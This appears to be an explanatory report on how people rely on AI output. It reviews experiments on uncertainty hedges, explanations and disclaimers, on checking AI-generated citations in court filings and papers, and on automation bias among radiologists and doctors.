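If an AI system is right 50% of the time, a hedge helps when it reduces people's reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones. If the system is right 90% of the time, the hedge must reduce reliance on wrong answers more than nine times as much as on right ones. Hedges that helped in this experiment could therefore do harm in a product that is usually right.

The experiment by Poelitz and colleagues shows that the placement of hedges matters a great deal. An AI system had to pick puzzle pieces based on a person's descriptions, and the person couldn't see its picks. The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people, divided into five groups, and asked whether they would accept each move or step in.

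| What the participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The system's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The description plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The description plus hedges based on the system's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and the puzzle board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

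People given only the original message accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description helped them considerably because they could compare it with the piece they had in mind. Adding hedges to known errors helped further, but only someone who already knows the right answers can place them this accurately.

A real product has to rely on the system's own uncertainty. Compared with the description alone, hedges based on that uncertainty reduced acceptance of right moves by 18.5 points and of wrong moves by only 6.9, so people became more cautious overall and worse at telling right moves from wrong ones. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, and the participants judged recordings instead of working with the system.

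The hedges failed because the system's stated uncertainty was no better than chance at predicting errors on the moves used in this experiment (AUROC 0.5). In separate tests of three models, adding similar-looking pieces increased errors sharply but barely raised uncertainty. The models often switched to a single wrong look-alike and were almost as confident in it as in the right piece. A legal research tool could likewise confuse two cases with similar names and give the wrong one without a hedge.

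### Explanations

An explanation can help people find an error if it exposes a faulty step, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the system provided sources.

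Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an AI system's explanation from the effect of its answer. They gave 27 people visual puzzles and let them revise their choice twice, first after seeing the system's answer and then after seeing an explanation, either text or a heatmap of the image. They had told participants that the system was right about 76% of the time.

| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
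|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the system's answer improved participants' accuracy, but the explanation only raised their confidence. If the system performed as well as they had been told, they would have done much better by accepting every answer. With 27 people, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from explanations, but a second experiment with 100 people found no significant benefit either.

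Explanations did help in a third experiment, with 80 people and questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI system was again right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its probabilities got 47.0%. Explanations written by a language model raised people's accuracy to 72.5%, above the system's own. People who saw these explanations accepted 89.2% of the right answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%, not significantly better than with no explanation.

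The results may differ between the tasks because some explanations are easier to check than others. An LSAT question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of a written argument with the text. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture. If this is right, explanations should help a lawyer who has the contract open more than a patient who can't tell whether a medical claim is true. Even on the LSAT questions, though, people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

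An explanation can also give the reasons for a system's uncertainty, for instance that two pieces of evidence conflict. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), develops a method for explaining the sources of uncertainty in automated fact-checking. Sun warns that a readable and persuasive explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and may then give users unjustified confidence. An explanation of uncertainty could mislead in the same way if the conflict it describes is not what made the model uncertain.

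### Scores and highlighted words

A long answer can contain both well-known facts and guesses, and a single uncertainty score can't show which is which. In theory, marking each part separately directs people to the doubtful ones. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* with 192 people who did not work in medicine. The participants answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong, and could follow links or search the web.

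One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or the answer with uncertain words shaded in red. The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

| Format | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% | 66% |
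| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

No format improved the share of correct decisions, and the differences in that column are small enough to be chance. Highlighting made people agree with the system more often overall. Perhaps they took the words without highlights as confirmed. That would be a mistake, because the highlights came from token probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to use that wording, so a false claim in standard medical phrasing could have no highlights. Some participants said the highlights had shown them where to check.

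People who saw scores for each step followed fewer links and made fewer web searches than those who saw no uncertainty, although they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without outside sources. If so, it worked no better than those sources, since accuracy stayed the same. A company that measured only acceptance would have missed this drop in outside checking, which could matter more in work where such checks catch most errors.

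The three formats also differed in how the researchers calculated and displayed the uncertainty, so the experiment can't show whether the level of detail caused the different results. The underlying signals were probably overconfident, and better ones might produce better decisions.

### General disclaimers

The notice "AI can make mistakes" looks the same under every answer, so it can't help a user tell a right answer from a wrong one. A system that attaches 60% confidence to everything has the same problem. At most, the notice can make people more careful in general or keep them from using the system for unsuitable tasks.

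Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings work better than the standard notice. Of the 500 adults in the United States who took part, 116 saw only the standard notice. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models with an example from a conversation about health. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

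The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. Explaining how language models produce errors made no clear difference. The cards also did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot. Their average confidence was 3.85, compared with 3.97 for people who saw only the notice, a difference that could be due to chance.

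In an exploratory analysis, the effect depended on how much participants already knew about AI. Those who knew more were more confident in these decisions if they had read the cards. Those who knew less lost more trust and gained no such confidence. The cards also reduced people's preference for chatbots over web search for medical questions, but people still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship. The shift away from chatbots for medical questions may be sensible, but people who stop trusting a chatbot might turn to a worse website rather than a doctor, and Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone made a better decision.

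### Choosing a format

Confidence scores are most useful when an organisation has measured how often answers at each score are right and told its staff what to do at each one. For example, a benefits office could require a second caseworker to review every draft scored below 90%. Without such a rule, each caseworker has to decide what 85% means, and Kim and colleagues note that even experts often misinterpret numerical uncertainty.

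Stating uncertainty in words suits people who use a system occasionally and haven't learned to read its confidence scores. A hedge should appear only where the system is much more likely to be wrong than usual, and it works better if it also tells the user what to do. Unlike "I may be wrong", the hedge "I don't know which country's time limit you need" shows the user which fact to supply. The models that Poelitz and colleagues tested rarely asked for clarification. When they had to work from pictures of a puzzle, GPT-4.1 did so in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-5 in 16.7%.

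Highlighting uncertain passages makes the most sense in a long document when the reader has the source at hand, such as a doctor comparing a summary with the patient's record. The highlights need to mark doubtful facts rather than unusual wording, and they don't help the reader find omissions. The reader also has to know that unmarked passages can be wrong.

A general disclaimer should appear before the user's first question, while they are still deciding whether to use the system. It is more useful if it names specific tasks, for instance by telling patients not to use a chatbot to calculate a child's medicine dose.

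## Checking citations and quotations

A citation lets a reader who doubts an answer check it against a source, such as a court judgment, an article or a web page. But language models can invent sources and misdescribe real ones, so the citation needs checking too. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, argues that a list of sources often shows only that the sources exist, and not always reliably. The reader still has to check separately whether a source supports the specific claim and whether it is good enough for their purpose.

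### The five steps of a check

| Step | Example of a failure | Who or what can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The source exists | No court ever decided the cited case | Software, by searching a database |
| 2. It is the source described | The title is real, but the authors are wrong | Software, by comparing each detail with the database record |
| 3. The quotation is exact | The quoted sentence is not in the judgment | Software, if it has the full text |
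| 4. The passage supports the claim | The sentence comes from a judge who disagreed with the ruling | A reader who knows the subject |
| 5. The source still holds | A higher court has since overruled the case | Software for known changes, and a reader to judge whether they matter |

The first three steps compare one text with another, so software can do them reliably if its database is complete. The fourth requires someone to understand both the claim and the source. Language models can attempt it, but they make mistakes.

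The fifth step is easy to forget because an outdated source can pass the first four. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, about US abortion law, and it applied the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. That case exists and did set out the test, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022. Legal databases mark overruled cases, and medical databases mark retracted articles. If a later court rejected only part of a judgment, however, the reader has to work out which part.

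Court filings give a rough idea of how often each kind of error occurs. LawDistrict, a legal documents company, analysed 3,609 AI errors in US cases. According to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. Software could have caught the invented citations and false quotations, which make up nearly three-quarters of the errors. The real share of misrepresented cases is probably higher, because they are harder to notice than invented ones.

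### How retrieval changes the typical error

Many legal and medical products use retrieval-augmented generation. The system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question, then gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can cite these documents instead of reconstructing a reference from memory. This removes most invented sources, but the model can still misread a document or cite it for a claim that the document doesn't support.

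*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a checking system called SourceCheckup. It generates medical questions, collects chatbots' answers with their sources, splits each answer into single statements, and uses a language model to check whether the sources support each one. An earlier version of the study covered 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, according to Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research.

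That version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found that models without web access produced working links only 40% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 with web search had no problem with invented links, but nearly half of its answers contained a statement that its sources did not support. The 2025 article found a similar problem in the later GPT-4o with web search, where about 30% of statements lacked support. Across all the models tested, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported.

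These figures measure how often a reader who follows the link will fail to find the evidence. They are not rates of false medical advice, because an unsupported statement may still be true. SourceCheckup's own verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time, which is good enough for comparing models but not for replacing a reader in a clinic.

A smaller test of advice about surgery for hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis, found that products differed greatly in how many of their references could be verified. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers looked up every reference. They verified all 47 from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, but classified 13 of DeepSeek's 39 as invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no invented references, mainly because 34 of its 40 were mentions of guidelines too vague to look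 up. The reviewers agreed on only 81% of the references before discussing their differences, so sorting references into real, partly real and invented takes some judgment.

The best-known test of retrieval in law is by Magesh and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. They wrote more than 200 legal questions, registered their plan before running the main test, and reviewed every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. By that definition, tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

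Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, was accurate on 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, because it either declined to answer or didn't support its answer with proper citations.

Magesh and colleagues give several reasons why retrieval fails in law. Some questions have no single document that answers them. A search based on similar wording can return a case from the wrong state or decade. Even with the right document, the model may repeat a general rule it saw far more often in training when the document describes an exception. Tools that use retrieval can also still invent sources. Westlaw's tool attributed a statement about deadlines to a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules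 that does not exist.

These measurements are more than two years old, and the products have changed since, so the rates may no longer apply. But the problem persists. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer whose filing contained errors admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

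### How well automated checkers work

Invented references also get past the experts who review scientific papers. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, audited the 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It found invented references in 53 of them, or 1.1%, as Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) report in *HALLMARK*. The true number may be higher, because the audit may have missed some. In medicine, false citations can affect patients. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Citation integrity in the AI era* that they may distort estimates of risk and recommendations for treatment.

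Conferences and journals have begun to screen references with software, but the software makers' claims have been hard to compare. Most checkers are proprietary, and *CiteAudit* (2026) notes that their makers have not released a common test. Some evaluations also don't measure how often a checker wrongly flags genuine references. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) ran a checker on 100 invented references from NeurIPS papers, and the checker flagged 94. The six it missed happened to resemble a real paper in both title and authors. Because the test included no genuine references, a checker that flagged everything would have scored 100.

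False alarms matter because flagging a citation can amount to an accusation against a named author. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) used a language model to search the web for 75 references that the study's software had classified as invented, and found that eight were real.

*HALLMARK* measures both missed errors and false alarms. Its main test set contains 1,119 computer science references, some genuine and some false. The false ones range from complete inventions to real papers with the wrong authors or conference, and the researchers made most of them by altering real references. The test covers only the first two steps of a check. The last column of the table below is calculated from the first two columns. It shows how many flags would be correct if 2% of references were false, a rate Kim, Brendel and Reizinger consider realistic for a conference.

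| Checker | False references caught | Genuine references flagged | Correct flags if 2% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the reference's DOI (a permanent code for a publication) | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91% | 70% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
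| bibtex-updater, a rule-based program | 82% | 5% | 25% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 with database searches | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Suppose a conference uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to screen 1,000 references, 20 of them false. The model catches 18 of the false ones but also flags about 158 genuine references. Since most flagged references are genuine, nobody should reject a paper because of a flag alone. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, this takes about 15 hours, compared with 83 hours to check all 1,000 references by hand, so the model saves a lot of work. DeepSeek-V3.2 would flag about 700 references and save little.

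Database searches did not reduce GPT-5.1's false alarms. No database covers every paper, and the model tended to flag a reference after a single failed search. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger recommend flagging a reference as false only if several databases lack it or its details contradict a record. They also recommend having a person check doubtful references.

The system in the last row of the table divides the work in a similar way. The rule-based program settles the references it can match or refute, and the language model checks only the uncertain ones. The result is impressive, but the researchers wrote bibtex-updater while developing the test, and they describe its scores as an upper bound. A checker may do worse on new kinds of false reference.

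Models that check references from memory do worse on recent papers. On a separate set of references from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of the genuine ones, probably because many were published after its training data ended. Results can also shift when a vendor makes changes. In the main test, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of the genuine references in May 2026 and 15% in September, so a journal that measured its false-alarm rate in May would have had an outdated figure by September.

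The ranking of the checkers also depends on what counts as a false reference. If citing a real paper with the wrong conference is treated as harmless, the rule-based program does better alone than combined with a language model. Before buying a checker, an organisation should therefore decide whether it wants to find only invented references or every wrong detail.

### What court filings show

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, is the largest public record of such errors in real use. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) counted 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December. The database held 1,870 cases on 11 August 2026, according to Mondaq (2026), and 2,184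 on 10 October, according to Vaquill. Of those 2,184 cases, 1,492 were in the United States.

The total has grown by about five cases a day since December 2025, but courts aren't necessarily seeing more of them each month. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports new research showing that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The total can keep rising at the same pace if contributors are still adding older decisions.

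Nobody can calculate an error rate from this database, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. The count of errors is also incomplete. An invented case enters the database only if someone notices it, a court discusses it, and someone reports the decision to Charlotin or he finds it himself. The database omits errors that lawyers caught before filing and errors that nobody caught. A rise in cases could therefore mean more errors, more use of AI or more careful opponents.

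Among the entries, Vaquill counted 885 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases record a professional sanction. The database doesn't identify the AI tool in 466 of the lawyers' cases, so it can't show which products are safest either. It is most useful as a collection of failures, because the judgments often describe in detail how the people who should have caught the error missed it.

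### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

In June 2025, Steven Feldman, a lawyer for Affable Avenue, asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a trademark case brought by the toy company Flycatcher. His brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. In February 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla described in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* how this happened.

Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant in the case, found the errors. He emailed Feldman a list of them and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman replied that he could not verify some citations because he had given up an expensive database subscription, and asked MacMull to check a new draft. MacMull refused and wrote to the court.

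Under oath, Feldman said he had found cases through Google and vLex, a research platform with AI features. He then reviewed the brief with AI in three rounds: he ran some of the arguments through vLex, used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and finally "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". He admitted he had never fully checked the citations himself. He sometimes used a bar association library with free access to the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis, but said he had not had time to go there.

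His next two filings also contained errors. In a letter explaining the false citations, he attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca*, a real 2023 case about invented citations, but the words came from an article about that case. He then filed a draft brief that cited *Himmelstein v. Comcast* with the volume and page number of a different judgment. To prove the case existed, he sent the court a screenshot of search results showing a real case with almost the same name, but that case had a different citation and concerned another area of law. The case he had meant to cite was the first result in the same screenshot.

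Failla entered judgment against Affable because of its lawyer's conduct, without a trial on the claims. In October 2026 she also ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 towards MacMull's fees and costs (National Law Review, 2026).

Feldman described three rounds of AI review, but Failla did not believe much of his account. She rejected his suggestion that the automated checks had introduced the errors and found that he had used AI to generate the false citations. The case therefore can't show how well Paxton AI or vLex detects invented cases. But a lawyer's statement that AI has reviewed a brief is little assurance that its citations are real, since searching for each case in Westlaw or Lexis would have exposed all 14 false ones here.

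### Reviews in which nobody opened the sources

Unlike Feldman, who worked alone, a law firm in Illinois had a written policy and several reviewers. The policy required lawyers who used AI to review its output "meticulously", and some of the firm's roughly 440 lawyers had published articles about the dangers of unverified AI. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, a partner with 11 years' experience used ChatGPT to write part of a brief. She knew other partners would review it, and they did. But the lead lawyer said he had not thought checking the cases was part of his final review, according to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*.

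When the other side reported an invented case, the lead lawyer argued that it was only one of 58. The plaintiffs' lawyers then read the cited cases and found 14 instances in which a case did not support the brief's claim, including invented quotations. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000, partly because the lawyers had been slow to disclose all the errors. Under the policy, the person who used AI had to check her own work, but apparently nobody else was responsible for opening the sources. A firm could close that gap by requiring a second lawyer to sign a list of the cases he or she has read.

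Opposing lawyers can also miss false citations, despite having a strong motive to find them. In *Dec v. Mullin*, decided by a federal appeals court in March 2026, a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases and used a false quotation. He had copied the citations from another brief. The opposing lawyers did not notice, which the judges wrote "also gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree", as reported in the National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026).

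The false citations in *Dec* supported a legal standard that both sides accepted. This limited the harm, and the court only admonished the lawyer, but it is probably also why nobody looked the cases up. People tend to check the claims they dispute, so an invented source for a correct claim can go unnoticed through several readings and pass from one brief to the next.

Judges make the same mistakes. A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision, quoted invented passages of a law and referred to statements by fictitious people. He acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool. In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled a later order and reassigned the case to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). An error in a judge's order is more dangerous than one in a brief, because the order takes effect unless someone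 challenges it.

### The cost of checking and the limits of a second AI tool

Looking up a source takes much less time than reading it. Suppose a brief cites 60 cases. If finding each case and comparing its name, citation and quotations takes two minutes, the first three steps take two hours. If reading the relevant passages and later decisions takes another ten minutes per case, the last two steps add ten hours. By comparison, MacMull asked for $43,086.59 for dealing with Feldman's errors. At his rate of $575 an hour, that equals about 75 hours, although the sum also covered his expenses and the work of claiming the money.

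An office that doesn't have time to read every source should still run the first three steps on every citation, including those for undisputed points. It can then read the sources that matter most to the decision. This approach will miss some misrepresented sources, and even a complete check doesn't cover omissions or uncited false statements.

Asking a second AI tool to check the first saves reading time but can leave false quotations in place. A lawyer in Louisiana learned from a clerk that his draft contained invented quotations, asked the chatbot Claude to correct them, and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Mondaq reports two Connecticut cases from August 2026 in which a lawyer who had used three AI tools and a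 litigant who had consulted four platforms filed false quotations. These cases can't show how often a second tool fails, because courts never hear about the filings it corrected.

Using a language model to check citations calls for caution, mainly because a model working from memory has no independent evidence. It judges whether a citation looks right, and invented citations do. It may also share the mistakes of the model that wrote the citation. In *HALLMARK*, even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caught more false references from memory than any other model, missed 8% of them, mainly those with slightly altered titles or swapped authors. Charlotin, who sells his own AI citation checker, told the news agency AFP that he can't guarantee it won't make mistakes.

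An AI tool is more useful as a checker if it searches a database and shows the user what it found. For each citation, it can display the database record, the quoted sentence in its original context and, for a court case, any later decision that affects it. The user can then see whether the source exists and read the passage without searching for it. If the tool reports only "verified", the user has to trust it just as they would have to trust the system that wrote the citation.

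## Human review of AI output

Even a citation checker that shows its evidence leaves the judgment to a person. Many hospitals and public offices use human review as their main safeguard and require someone to approve each AI output before anyone acts on it. To stop an error, the reviewer has to notice it, distrust the output enough to investigate, find the right answer and overrule the system. A reviewer who completes each step 80% of the times they reach it will stop only about 41% of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

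### Where reviewers fail

Rare errors are hard to notice. A caseworker who reviews 50 drafts a day from a system with a 1% error rate will get one wrong draft every two days on average. The other 99 drafts are right, so skipping the check almost never causes a visible problem. Confident wording may also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, José Daniel Sánchez (2026) considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

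A reviewer can also overlook an error because the system draws their attention elsewhere. In an eye-tracking experiment described in the review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI had missed, the median share they found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, the readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The experiment was small and deliberately contained many AI errors, but it suggests that people can take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

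Warning people may not be enough to make them distrust an AI output. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

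A reviewer who suspects an error still needs an independent view of the case to find the right answer. A doctor who reads an AI summary without opening the patient's record can't see what the summary leaves out. If a careful check takes 15 minutes and the office allows three, the reviewer can only judge whether the draft looks right. People tend to defer more to output that is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education.

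A doctor who reviews a single alert may notice that it is wrong, but needs data on many patients to work out how often that happens. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

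Overruling the system takes effort and can carry personal risk. Accepting a draft may take one click, but rejecting it means writing a new one and perhaps explaining why. A correction also has to reach the person who is about to act, as the Kenwood case showed.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how often radiologists rate a breast X-ray correctly when an apparent AI system suggests the wrong rating. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

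| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that checked only those cases would have seen little difference between novices and experts. When the suggestions were wrong, the experts did more than twice as well as the novices but still misrated over half of the mammograms. The novices were also more likely than the other groups to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, which could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

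The table can't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did compared with having no AI, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram. Right suggestions may have raised the figures in the middle column. The AI system was also simulated, and no patient depended on the ratings. Its error rate of 30% on the last 40 mammograms was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Sánchez's review therefore treats the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but doesn't use its figures as estimates for routine screening. The high error rate could bias the result in either direction. Radiologists might be less alert to a better system's errors, because rare errors give them less reason to be suspicious, but they would also have fewer wrong suggestions to follow.

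*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller experiment, did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave this rating 19 times both with and without it. Experience seems to have protected them fully here but only partly in the mammogram experiment. With so few readers, the difference between the two experiments could be due to chance. It could also be due to the task or to how easily an expert can recognise a false mark.

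### Doctors with advice from language models

Early evidence on language models suggested that doctors might ignore good advice as well as follow bad advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) tested 50 physicians on difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial didn't test either explanation. The model dates from 2023, and a later trial found a modest benefit from GPT-4 on patient care tasks.

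More recent trials have separated the effects of right and wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians received six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the model's original advice, and the other half received advice with serious errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases.

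Physicians given unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Three of the six cases had no inserted errors in either group, so the loss on the other three was probably larger, about 28 points if they accounted for the whole difference. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that using the advice was optional and that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

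In a Turkish study of breast imaging, junior doctors were less accurate when AI gave them wrong advice, even though they had some doubts about it. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases written by GPT-4 Turbo and checked by two radiologists. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that agreed or disagreed with the experts' view. Among residents in their first three years of training, the share who recommended the right next step fell from 77.3% with a right estimate to 45.3% with a wrong one. On the malignant cases, it fell from 92% to 48%. The share among advanced residents barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%.

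The junior residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 3 on a five-point scale, compared with 1 among the advanced residents. The junior residents were unsure about the AI but probably lacked the knowledge to correct it. Even when the estimates were right, they chose the right BI-RADS group for only 44% of the malignant cases. The residents read text descriptions, not images. The wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, and smaller errors might have misled the advanced residents too.

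Experiments like these can overstate overreliance if they count every error a doctor shares with the AI, because a doctor may make the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) presents a way to measure how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only some.

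When the doctors could see the AI assistant's suggestions, they included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of cases, compared with 62.3% when they couldn't. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. More than two-thirds of the matching errors might therefore have happened anyway. The 17-point difference may be due to overreliance, but the trial results aren't precise enough to confirm this because the plausible range is from slightly below zero to 37 points.

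There is also reason for caution about the overall benefit, because the doctors without AI suggestions could not look anything up, the cases were deliberately difficult, and at least one of the researchers works for the assistant's manufacturer. In an exploratory analysis, nearly all the benefit came from the harder cases. On the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant. If that result is confirmed, a clinic could do better by showing suggestions only when a doctor asks for help.

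The format of the advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases with images. Some worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The table gives ranges because the results depended on whether the model's explanation was right.

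| Format | First diagnosis right (GPT-4 alone) | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the ranked list followed wrong first choices far more often than the others. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so readers stop considering other possibilities. They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists find errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the list, because radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses about as often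 as those shown a single diagnosis.

Part of the advantage arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason step by step. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in an analysis that controlled for this, but the advantage was no longer significant on cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format. The model alone did better than every group of radiologists.

### When a person makes the result worse

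A reviewer who corrects many errors can still lower accuracy by overruling right answers. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 cases right. The reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 errors (60%) but wrongly changes 95 of the right answers (10%), leaving 115 errors instead of 50. In this example, review lowers accuracy if the reviewer wrongly changes more than 30 right answers, about 3%. That limit gets tighter as the system gets more accurate.

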